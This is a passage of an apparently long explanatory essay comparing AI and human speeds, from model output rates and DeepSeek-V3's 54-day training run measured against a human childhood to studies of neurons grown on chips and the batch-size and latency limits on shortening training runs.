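| GPT-4, April 2023 | not published | 8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | not published | about 54 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | not published | 68 | 8 | 0.7 |
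| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | not published | about 170 | 20 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | not published | up to 300 | 36 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | not published | up to 750 | 90 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Cerebras | 405 billion | 969 | 116 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, Cerebras | 27 billion | 1,500 | 180 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | almost 17,000 | 2,000 | 180 |

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the service or the chip. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figures are maximums and that the company hasn't said what share of requests reaches them.

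### From tokens to answers

Many current models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of hidden tokens to work through a problem before answering. Each hidden token takes as long to produce as a token of the answer. Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second and needs 10,000 hidden tokens before a 500-token answer. It finishes after 175 seconds, and a person who already knew what to say could type the answer in about the same time. At 750 tokens a second, the model would finish in 14 seconds.

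Er reports that in Cerebras's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, set to reason at length, answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. If the questions ran one after another, they took an average of 16 seconds each, enough time for at most 12,000 tokens per question, including hidden reasoning. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would need 24 minutes for that many.

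Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes on the same exam, seven times as long as Sol, although Er says Sol writes eleven times faster. Sol may have written more tokens per question, or both models may have spent time on things other than writing. Er doesn't give token counts, so the reason is unclear.

Time not spent generating text matters even more in office work. On GDP-Val, a set of professional tasks, Cerebras found that Ultrafast finished only 5.6 times faster than the standard service. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went on work the faster chips didn't speed up, such as running programs or waiting for other systems. Even a model that wrote instantly would then finish these tasks less than nine times faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers similarly warns that the mode increases the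 rate of output but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token.

Some work benefits from most of the extra speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the service to diagnose system failures, where each check depends on the result of the last. OpenAI also says that research teams that used to run experiments overnight could fit several rounds into a working day.

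### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023, Steinhardt predicted that the large models of 2030 would write five times as many words per minute as a person thinks, with a middle range of 0.5 to 20 times. He put the human rate at 380 words a minute and assumed that companies would run their chips for maximum throughput. Ordinary services now write at six to eight times the human rate, which passed his central estimate four years early but is well within his range.

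He expected about five mainly because further speed would bring diminishing practical benefits. That reasoning made sense for a chatbot whose user reads every word, but it applies much less to reasoning models and coding agents, because nobody reads most of their output.

Steinhardt also predicted that an owner could run the same model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens a second, for five times the cost per token (*k* = 5). GPT-5.6 Sol has reached 90 times human speed, but with special chips rather than the method he described. The fast modes whose prices are known offer less speed for the money than he expected. He suggested thinking of such a system as a sped-up worker with an unusual set of skills rather than a sped-up human, since it would fail at some tasks that people find easy.

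Steinhardt also forecast throughput. The computation used to train a model is enough to run it for a very long time. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and one forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same computation is enough for about 900 billion passes. At 500 tokens a minute, that is 3,400 years of continuous thinking. Steinhardt expected training runs to grow about 33,000-fold by 2030. After adjusting for larger models and a shortage of text, he estimated 1.8 million years, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million.

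The speeds in the table can't confirm this number, because they are the speeds one user gets, not a measure of how many copies a company could run. By the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and a forward pass takes 2, training on one token uses as much compute as three forward passes. For its training compute to equal 1.8 million years of thinking, a model would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens.

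Steinhardt adds that at five times human speed, the copies could do all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. To finish that quickly, the company would need about six times as many chips as it used for training. Steinhardt assumes elsewhere that the training run lasts up to 1.2 years, and the same chips would need just as long to repeat that amount of computation. Running each copy five times faster wouldn't shorten this time, because the chips could then run only a fifth as many copies.

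## A language model's training run beside a human childhood

A model that writes 60 tokens a second produces text about eleven times as fast as a person reads. The difference looks far larger in training, because a company can put more text through a model in a few weeks than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. The training-time gap is the difference between the calendar time a network takes to learn from a body of experience and the time a person would need to learn from the same amount.

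### Fifty-four days of reading

Most AI companies don't publish enough information for anyone to work out the gap for their models. The Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. The model is old by current standards, but its technical report gives the amount of text, the batch sizes, the number of chips and the hours they ran. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour).

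| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 2.664 million chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips | 1,301 hours, or 54 days |
| Reading speed | 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 4.68 million seconds | 3.2 million tokens a second |
| Amount of text | 14.8 trillion tokens × 0.75 words | 11.1 trillion words |
| Time for a person | 11.1 trillion words ÷ 4 words a second | 88,000 years |
| Ratio | 88,000 years ÷ 54 days | about 590,000 |

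Steinhardt's calculation assumes a person who reads four words a second and never sleeps. Someone who reads 300 words a minute, also without sleeping, would finish in 70,000 years. Someone who reads four words a second for only eight hours a day would need 264,000 years. The ratio therefore lies between about 470,000 and 1.8 million, depending on the assumed reading speed and hours.

The ratio depends on both the speed of each chip and the number of chips. One H800 processed about 1,540 tokens a second, 290 times a person's reading pace, and DeepSeek ran 2,048 of them in parallel. A crowd of 590,000 people could also read 11.1 trillion words in 54 days by dividing up the text, but each person would know only their own share. The model learns from all of the text because it has a single set of parameters, and every passage that any chip processes changes them.

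### Twenty seconds for one step

For most of the run, each batch held 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. At 3.2 million tokens a second, each training step took about 20 seconds. The batches were smaller at the start, and the full run took roughly 240,000 steps.

DeepSeek's cluster changed its model's parameters about three times a minute, or once every twenty seconds. That is slow compared with the time people need to remember a burned hand or a name they have just heard. According to Olin-Ammentorp, people form short-term memories within seconds, integrate new knowledge with what they already know during hours of sleep, and build skills over days or months. A person who learned something three times a minute for 16 hours a day would reach 240,000 changes in less than three months.

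The run covers so much text because each step processes a batch of 63 million tokens. A person would need 137 days without a break to read that much, but the chips process it in 20 seconds by working on the passages at the same time. However, the network uses the same parameters for every passage in the batch, so nothing it could learn from one passage helps it with another until the step is over. A person who reads a chapter on fractions and then one on percentages can use the first to understand the second, but the network can't do this if the chapters are separate passages in the same batch.

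If DeepSeek had instead updated the model after every passage, as a person might, the run would have needed 3.6 billion steps. Even at one second per step, that would take 115 years. Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, extra passages add little to each step.

Teaching a finished model something new can also be slow. Companies adapt models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that this takes between 0.1% and 1% of the computation of the original run. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be 1.3 to 13 hours on the same 2,048 chips. Fine-tuning also tends to make a model lose some of its general knowledge. Less demanding methods change only a small share of the parameters. An owner can also avoid training altogether by putting the new information in the text the model reads before it answers.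 The model can use that information at once, but doesn't retain it after the text is removed.

### Energy

An H800 draws up to 700 watts, so 2.664 million chip-hours come to at most 1,865 megawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. By this count, the training run took about as much energy as 530 childhoods.

The figure for the chips leaves out the servers' ordinary processors, memory and network equipment, as well as the cooling for all the hardware. It also leaves out later stages of training, in which DeepSeek taught the model to handle longer texts and follow instructions. DeepSeek's report lists another 124,000 chip-hours for these stages, which adds less than 5%. The report excludes the earlier research and trial runs from which DeepSeek learned how to train the model, and these could be a much larger omission. On the other hand, chips don't always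 draw their full rated power.

The figure for the child is incomplete too. A brain can't grow up without a body, and parents and teachers put many years of their own energy into each child. Counting only the brain therefore understates the energy a childhood takes, much as counting only the chips does for a training run.

Per token of text, however, the model used less energy than a brain does. DeepSeek's chips used about 0.45 joules for each token in training. A person who reads four words a second takes in about 5.3 tokens a second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 3.75 joules per token, eight times as much. Olin-Ammentorp finds that some trained models running on ordinary graphics chips also use no more energy per token than a brain does in conversation. He puts the brain's use at 2 to 6 joules per token, assuming that people converse at 100 to 300 words a minute and that each word is two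 tokens.

The training run used far more energy than a childhood because the model read so much, not because it read inefficiently. A human brain would take 88,000 years to read the same 11.1 trillion words and would use about 15,400 megawatt-hours.

DeepSeek also had to use the training energy only once. Anyone can download the parameters and run a copy, whereas every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. If 530 copies do useful work, the training energy per copy falls to the energy of one childhood, though each copy still needs power to run.

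### How many words a child hears

A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of this amount of language. In 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. They used an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. They rounded this up to a limit of 100 million words, and ran a separate contest with a limit of 10 million.

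DeepSeek-V3 trained on 110,000 times as many words as the larger limit. Reading would not close the gap, because a teenager who reads for an hour every day at four words a second adds about 5 million words a year, which at most doubles or triples the total.

By age twelve, a child has encountered 100 million words. At the speed of DeepSeek's training run, the chips would process that many in 42 seconds, which is two training steps. A new network would learn almost nothing from two steps of ordinary training. The cluster processes words hundreds of thousands of times faster than a child, but most of that speed makes up for how little the network learns from each word.

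A model can learn more from the same amount of text if its design or training changes. BabyLM entrants could go over the same text many times and change the design of the network, and the organisers reported that the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. That comparison used the contest's own tests, which cover grammar and fairly basic understanding, so a model can do well on them without having the knowledge of DeepSeek-V3 or a twelve-year-old.

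Games show the same pattern without any question about what counts as a word. AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind, taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, and Yudkowsky has pointed out that within about a day it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Jacob Cannell replies in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that AlphaZero ran on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any human expert could in a lifetime. He sees no advantage over the brain in how much it learned from each game. Yudkowsky is right about how little time it took, and surpassing centuries of human play in a day is fast in a sense that matters. But AlphaZero did so by playing more games, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go exactly and with very little computation.

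### Sight, touch and evolution

One can object that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Children see, touch and hear the things that people talk about, and a word means more to someone who can see what the speaker is pointing at.

The amount of this extra information depends heavily on how one counts it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses output about a billion bits a second, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁷ bits over 20 years at 16 waking hours a day. DeepSeek's training text, stored as ordinary characters, takes up about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a young adult has received about 800 times as much data as the model. Olin-Ammentorp gives a higher rate for the senses, 2 gigabytes a second, which would make the result 16 times larger. But his own ratio of 10⁸ between sensory input and behavioral output fits the lower rate better.

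Most of those bits are redundant, though. A wall, for example, looks much the same from one second to the next, and neighbouring points on it look alike. Zheng and Meister found that people memorise and act at 10 bits a second. At that rate, the waking hours of twenty years come to about 4 billion bits. At four bits a token, the model's text carries 6 × 10¹³ bits, or 14,000 times as much.

The right figure for learning must lie somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. Children born blind still learn to speak and reason, which suggests that the volume of visual data explains little of the difference in language. But these children also touch things, move around and talk with people who answer them, and a model does none of this during its main training run.

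Evolution's contribution is harder to compare. Natural selection shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a child doesn't start as a random network, as a language model does. The human genome's 3 billion or so letters would fit in 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. Genes can supply the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some instincts, and leave most of the detail to experience.

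A language model doesn't start from nothing either. Cannell argues that evolution kept finding similar solutions in different lines of animals, and that researchers have copied or rediscovered many of them in a much shorter time. Engineers chose DeepSeek-V3's layers and learning rule after decades of such work, and its training text was written by people who had already observed the world and argued about it. If we count evolution as part of the child's learning, we should also count the research and the writing as part of the model's. This makes the 110,000-fold difference in words hard to interpret, but I don't see how it could make the difference disappear.

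### A lifetime of computation

Cannell compares amounts of computation, which avoids the problems of counting words or sensory input. He assumes that a brain's synapses handle about 10¹⁴ signals a second and that it learns for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Multiplying these gives 10²³ operations.

Most neurons are silent at any moment, and the brain does work only at the synapses that receive a spike, whereas a graphics chip usually multiplies everything, including the zeros. Cannell thinks a chip might therefore need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second. That raises the lifetime total from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and he takes those two figures as his range for the brain.

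Other figures for the brain give similar totals. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 spikes a second and 500 trillion synapses (he writes "billions", which must be a slip). Over Cannell's 32 years, this gives 3.5 × 10²³ operations. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴, and his full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶. Using 20 years instead of 32 would lower each total by about a third, which is small compared with these uncertainties.

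Cannell puts GPT-4's training at perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, at the top of his range for the brain. OpenAI hasn't published the number. DeepSeek-V3 used less. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the usual rule gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A brain that did 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need 105 years, a long human life, to do the computation that DeepSeek's cluster did in 54 days. The cluster therefore computed about 700 times as fast as a single brain, a far smaller ratio than the 590,000 for reading. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 800 because the model does much less computation for each word than a brain does in the time it takes to read one. Cannell tries to explain this difference with an argument about size and speed.

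Computers fall further behind on Cannell's second measure, the number of times they fetch a stored value from memory. A high-end graphics chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but only about 10¹² fetches, whereas a synapse holds its own strength. Cannell estimates 10²³ to 10²⁵ fetches for a human lifetime and 10²² for GPT-4. He doesn't know how much this matters for learning. To allow for it, he raises his estimate of the training that human-level AI would probably need on graphics chips to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

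Leading models have probably passed that range since he wrote. Olin-Ammentorp still uses 10²⁵ for the leading models of 2025, but he also cites growth of four to five times a year. If GPT-4 used 10²⁵ in 2023, growth at that rate would put the leading models of 2025 at 1.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁶.

We can't use the comparison to predict when a model will match a person. Cannell says that 10²⁵ operations could also produce a weather simulation or noise, and that the result depends on the network's design and how it learns. He uses the brain's total as a rough estimate of the computation a successful training run needs, and a hundredfold range is precise enough for that. The comparison suggests that successful training on this scale takes roughly a lifetime's worth of computation, which engineers can fit into weeks by using thousands of chips.

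### Living neurons against learning programs

People and language models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one learns more from each example than the other. The Australian company Cortical Labs has tried a much smaller comparison, between living neurons and learning programs. It grows the neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, connects them to a simple computer game, and gives the programs the same number of turns at the game.

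According to the description of *Human neurons just beat GPUs by 5,000x*, an episode of the podcast This Week in Startups, the neurons in this work needed 5,000 times fewer steps than a graphics chip to learn the same task, and the chip won only by running time 5,000 times faster. If both figures were exact, the two would finish together. The description doesn't name a paper, and the company's published comparisons point to other numbers.

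Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, had neural cultures play a simplified version of Pong, the early video game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. Each chip held about a million cells, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The choice of electrode gave its height, and the rate of the pulses, from 4 to 40 a second, gave its distance. Activity in other parts of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

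The neurons received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball, and four seconds of random pulses followed by a four-second rest when it missed. The idea is that neurons change in ways that make their input more predictable. A 20-minute session averaged 69 rallies, or one about every 17 seconds, and the response to the miss took up nearly half of that time.

The researchers then gave three standard learning programs 70 rallies each and repeated this 150 times with different random starting points. One, a Deep Q-Network (DQN), learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. The other two, A2C and PPO, adjust the chances of choosing each action. Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15. Only the living cultures significantly increased their average hits per rally, and only they significantly reduced the number of balls missed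 on the first serve. On a third measure, the share of rallies with at least three hits, A2C also improved in two of the three versions of the test.

In recordings of the cultures, activity at different electrodes became more strongly linked during play, but not when the neurons were left alone. This is some evidence that the cultures were changing in response to the game.

After tens of thousands of games, all three programs had overtaken the cultures. This suggests that the programs needed at least a few hundred times as many games as the cultures did, but the estimate comes from running one copy of each program and depends heavily on whether the comparison was fair to the programs.

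There are reasons to doubt that they did. In the first version, each program received the difference between two successive images of the game, which Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge made all three programs play noticeably worse. In the second, each program received the changes in the positions of the ball and paddle, and its network had no layer between input and output. Those inputs show how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are. The third version gave the ball's position but not the paddle's, whereas the neurons received signals about where the ball was relative to the paddle. The researchers got similar results when they tried other settings for the programs, but changing a setting such as learning speed doesn't supply the missing information.

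The human cultures also started badly. In one version, A2C and PPO had more hits per rally in the first five minutes. Starting lower gave the human cells more room to improve, so their large relative improvement is less impressive than it sounds, though they did end with more hits per rally than the programs.

A newer experiment gave the learning program a better chance. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had neurons steer through a six-by-six grid in search of food. A sensor signaled whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and the neurons could turn left, turn right or move forward. The researchers, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, tested about 1,300 ways of delivering the signals over 4,000 hours and kept the 12 that worked best. They tried about 9,500 settings for the opposing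 DQN.

The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the best DQNs over 150 consecutive steps, and 1.25 times as much over five rounds of 30 steps with a short rest after each. The DQNs needed at least four times as many rounds to match the score the cultures reached after five. Dishes without cells showed no such learning, and on average the improvement also vanished when the researchers shuffled the link between the neurons' activity and the moves.

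| | Pong (2025) | Food search (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice for both sides | about 70 rallies | 150 steps |
| Time the neurons needed | 20 minutes | about 15 to 30 minutes, plus rests |
| Extra practice the programs needed to catch up | tens of thousands of games | at least 4 times as many rounds |

A factor of four is much smaller than 5,000, and even this result depends on the program used for comparison. Zhou and colleagues let the DQN learn from each experience only once. DQNs normally store past experiences and go over them many times, which is one of the main ways they learn more from less experience. The task is also so small that a DQN is an odd choice. With three signals and three moves, there are only 27 fixed strategies, and a program that kept a simple table might find a good one quickly. Zhou and colleagues left out such programs because they wanted a network that learns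 in a more complex way. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of network, but it doesn't show that neurons need less practice than the best available program.

Another problem is that the reported scores come from the settings that did best, and some of those will have done well by luck. Zhou and colleagues chose the best DQNs in the same way, so this doesn't obviously favour the neurons. They also found that the good settings worked in cultures they hadn't used for the selection. But the improvement was modest even in the top tenth of settings, where the neurons responded to the signal with the correct move 35% of the time in the first round and 42% in the last, compared with 33% expected by chance.

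Before either comparison with learning programs, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, to the company's first Pong paper, from 2022, which described the neurons as showing sentience. A culture could learn from fewer games without being sentient, so the dispute over sentience doesn't settle whether cultures learn from fewer games than the programs do.

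The computer is much faster than the neurons. In the food search, each signal lasted two to four seconds with the best settings, and the feedback lasted twice as long, so one step took 6 to 12 seconds and the neurons needed at least a quarter of an hour in total. The DQN's network had a single hidden layer of eight units, and an ordinary computer could run it through four times as many steps in a few seconds. The equipment that kept one culture alive and connected drew about 23 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain uses.

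The programs could make up for needing more practice because their game could run as fast as the computer allowed. A language model can likewise process text as fast as its hardware allows, because the text is already written. A robot learning how a real cup slides across a table can't practice faster just because its processor is faster. More robots or a good simulation can help, but with one robot and a poor simulation, four times as many attempts take four times as long.

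## How far a training run can be shortened

DeepSeek-V3's training run took 54 days because it consisted of about 240,000 steps of roughly 20 seconds each. A company with more chips can shorten such a run by putting more text in each batch, so that the run needs fewer steps, or by dividing each batch among more chips, so that each step takes less time. Both methods eventually stop working, because a run needs some minimum number of steps and each step takes some minimum time.

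### Larger batches and fewer steps

Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that would reduce the network's errors on one batch of text. That direction is only an estimate of the best direction for all the training text, much as a poll estimates a country's opinion. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes the step nearly twice as useful. Once the batch is so large that another batch of the same size would give almost the same direction, doubling it again doubles the work for very little benefit.

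McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this tradeoff:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A training run takes S steps and processes E examples to reach a given level of performance. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that level with unlimited examples, and E_min is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples.

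Suppose a model needs at least 100,000 steps and at least 1 trillion tokens, so its critical batch size is 10 million tokens. Suppose also that the company adds chips in proportion to the batch size, which keeps every step at 20 seconds.

| Tokens per batch | Steps | Tokens processed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100,000 | 1.1 trillion | 255 days |
| 10 million (critical) | 200,000 | 2 trillion | 46 days |
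| 30 million | 133,000 | 4 trillion | 31 days |
| 100 million | 110,000 | 11 trillion | 25 days |
| 1 billion | 101,000 | 101 trillion | 23 days |

Increasing the batch from 1 million to 10 million tokens makes the run 5.5 times shorter and takes less than twice the computation. Increasing it from 10 million to a billion only halves the run and takes fifty times the computation. However many chips the company buys, larger batches can't shorten the run to less than 23 days.

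McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions", for example that the company always chooses the best step size. But when they trained networks on a range of tasks at many batch sizes, most of the results fitted the curve well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a simple network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to probably more than 10 million observations, for a program that plays the team game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during a run, because once a network has learned the obvious patterns, it takes more examples to work out what to change next.

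In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with the largest possible batch, using its entire collection of 50,000 pictures at every step. It needed 3,000 steps, 39 times fewer than the 117,000 of ordinary training. But ordinary training used 128 pictures per step and so processed about 15 million in total, whereas the full-batch run processed 150 million. The full-batch run also needed an extra correction at each step to match the accuracy of ordinary training, which added more computation. Ten times the computation is practical for a small collection of pictures, but 3,000 steps on all of DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 3,000 times the computation of the real run.

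### How the critical batch size grows

Recent experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text, but more slowly. If it grew as fast as the amount of text, larger runs would need no more steps than smaller ones.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps each needed to reach a target at different batch sizes. The critical batch size rose roughly with the square root of the model's size when they increased the model and the amount of training text together, and it rose about as much when they increased only the text. It barely changed when they increased only the model. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) also found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the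 model.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives Zhang and colleagues' formula for the critical batch size as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same exponent but a multiplier of 22.91. Under either formula, training on ten times as much text allows a batch about three times as large, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps.

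For DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the two versions give critical sizes of 27 and 35 million tokens, about half the batch that DeepSeek used. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues do, as the point where a run needs 20% more computation than an ideal one rather than 100% more. On the 2018 curve, the stricter threshold comes at a fifth of the batch size, so DeepSeek's critical size by the 2018 definition would be roughly 140 to 180 million tokens. DeepSeek's batch of 63 million was well below that, so exceeding the stricter threshold doesn't mean that it wasted half its computation.

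With those figures, batches of unlimited size could have cut DeepSeek's number of steps by a factor of three or four. At 20 seconds a step, the run would then have taken 14 to 17 days instead of 54. Halving the length of the run would have required 1.6 to 1.9 times the computation and three to four times the chips. These estimates are rough because DeepSeek trained on about 600 times as much text as Zhang and colleagues used in their longest runs.

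Researchers also disagree somewhat about how the critical size changes within a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. The largest batch that did no noticeable harm was close to zero at the start of the run, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens in both models. Merrill and colleagues say it isn't clear whether such a curve can produce the steady growth with the amount of training text that Zhang and colleagues found. Their test may also set the limit too low, since they gave each copy only a short time to recover from the change of batch size.

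The usual shortcut for predicting the critical size is to measure how much the examples in a batch disagree. McCandlish and colleagues found it accurate to within about a factor of ten, but Merrill and colleagues later found that its predictions were hundreds of times too small or worse. This makes the critical size harder to predict. It doesn't contradict the tradeoff between steps and examples, which McCandlish and colleagues checked with full training runs.

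A company can also start with small batches and use larger ones later. With this method, Merrill and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, and it ended slightly better than the original. DeepSeek raised its batch size during its run, so it already had some of this saving. Nobody has published comparable measurements for the largest models in these papers. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the scarcity of research on a related quantity, the batch size that gives the best final model, to the cost of the experiments.

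### The least time for one step

A training step could be much shorter than DeepSeek's twenty seconds, even though the layers have to run in order, forward and then backward. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate the minimum. They assume 100 layers with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or 400 in a row. They allow 9 microseconds for each, about half for the shortest multiplication Erdil had measured on an A100 and half for messages between chips. By these assumptions, the shortest possible step takes 3.6 milliseconds, about 5,500 times less than DeepSeek's.

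At that rate, 240,000 steps would take 14 minutes. Doing DeepSeek's arithmetic in that time would require almost 4 million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, but real chips would be idle most of the time, waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that once this happens, each chip's efficiency is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, eight times as many chips do four times as much work in the same time. Once fixed delays take up all the time, adding chips doesn't shorten the run any further.

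To find where this happens, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a run among chips. A company can split the batch, the layers, or individual matrices across chips. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the company can also put different groups of parameters on different chips. Large runs do best with a mixture of these methods. In the simulation, they assume that the company has three months and uses 20 training tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be an efficient use of computation. The simple formulas behind the simulation use a batch of 4 million tokens.

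With H100 chips, efficiency starts to fall at runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the computation of leading models in 2025. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run can't finish in three months with any number of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this limit the "latency wall" and compares it to a speed limit. The arithmetic is short enough to check:

largest number of parameters = (time allowed × batch size) ÷ (80 × layers × delay per multiplication)

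Training a model with 440 trillion parameters would take about three months, or 7.9 million seconds, because it would need 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each.

A brain-sized network would therefore fit under the limit. With 100 trillion parameters and 20 tokens for each, it would train on 2 quadrillion tokens, which a person would need 12 million years to read. The shortest possible run would take 500 million steps, or 21 days. Epoch AI thinks that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens could be available by 2030, counting images, video and repeated text. Money is a tighter limit, because the run would need about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

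The estimates depend heavily on batch size, because the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 4 million tokens was normal for GPT-3, but DeepSeek's was almost 16 times as large. If nothing else changed, that would raise the latency wall about 250-fold. The table shows how much the efficient range grows under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
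|---|---|
| H100 chips and networks as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ |
| The fastest links between all chips, not only within groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Batches that grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Shorter delays and the fastest links together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batches that grow as DeepSeek reported for earlier models | 3 × 10³³ |

Epoch AI's article on the simulation includes Zhang and colleagues' result as a revision because the result was published only a few days before the article. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the last row too optimistic. They also leave out chip failures, which interrupt large runs, so the real limits may be lower for any given batch size. Cutting the number of layers by some factor would raise the limits as much as enlarging the batch by the same factor, but researchers know little about how much quality a wide, shallow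 model would lose.

The simulation estimates how large a run can be in three months, but the same formulas can be used to estimate how short a given run can be. The size of the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of the time allowed. For one day instead of three months, it is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed. A company with about 110,000 chips might therefore repeat the 54-day run in little more than a day without wasting much of the chips' time. This would increase the training-time gap from 590,000 to around 30 million, with no change to the chips or to how the network learns.

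### Learning from long attempts

Such a run can be shortened so much because its text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text it learns from, one token after another. It attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training changes its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The next round of attempts should come from the improved model.

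Suppose each attempt at a long task takes 1 million tokens and the model writes 100 tokens a second. An attempt then lasts 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If the company waits for every attempt in a round to finish before it updates the model, 1,000 successive updates take about 116 days. More chips let the model make more attempts per round, but they don't shorten the rounds.

A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute would take 3.8 years to make 1,000 such attempts in a row, so the model is only 12 times faster. With 1,000 attempts in each round, it gets 3,800 years of practice in those 116 days, but it has only 1,000 chances to improve from one round to the next. McCandlish and colleagues expected useful batches to be especially large for tasks with long-delayed rewards, because it is hard to tell which of many actions led to success. Large rounds can therefore reduce the number of updates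 a model needs, up to the same kind of limit as in ordinary training.

A model that writes faster can finish a training run sooner. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, the writing in the example would take 15 days. But if each attempt included a day-long experiment, 1,000 rounds would take at least 2.7 years even if the model wrote instantly.

The company can also overlap the rounds. If it starts a new group of attempts every 17 minutes, ten groups are in progress at once, and 1,000 updates take 12 days instead of 116. This requires ten times as many chips for writing. The model also changes ten times while each group is being written, so the attempts may contain mistakes that the current model would no longer make. The overlap saves time only if the model can still learn nearly as much from these older attempts, since otherwise it needs more updates to reach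 the same level.

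## Artificial neurons and simulated brains

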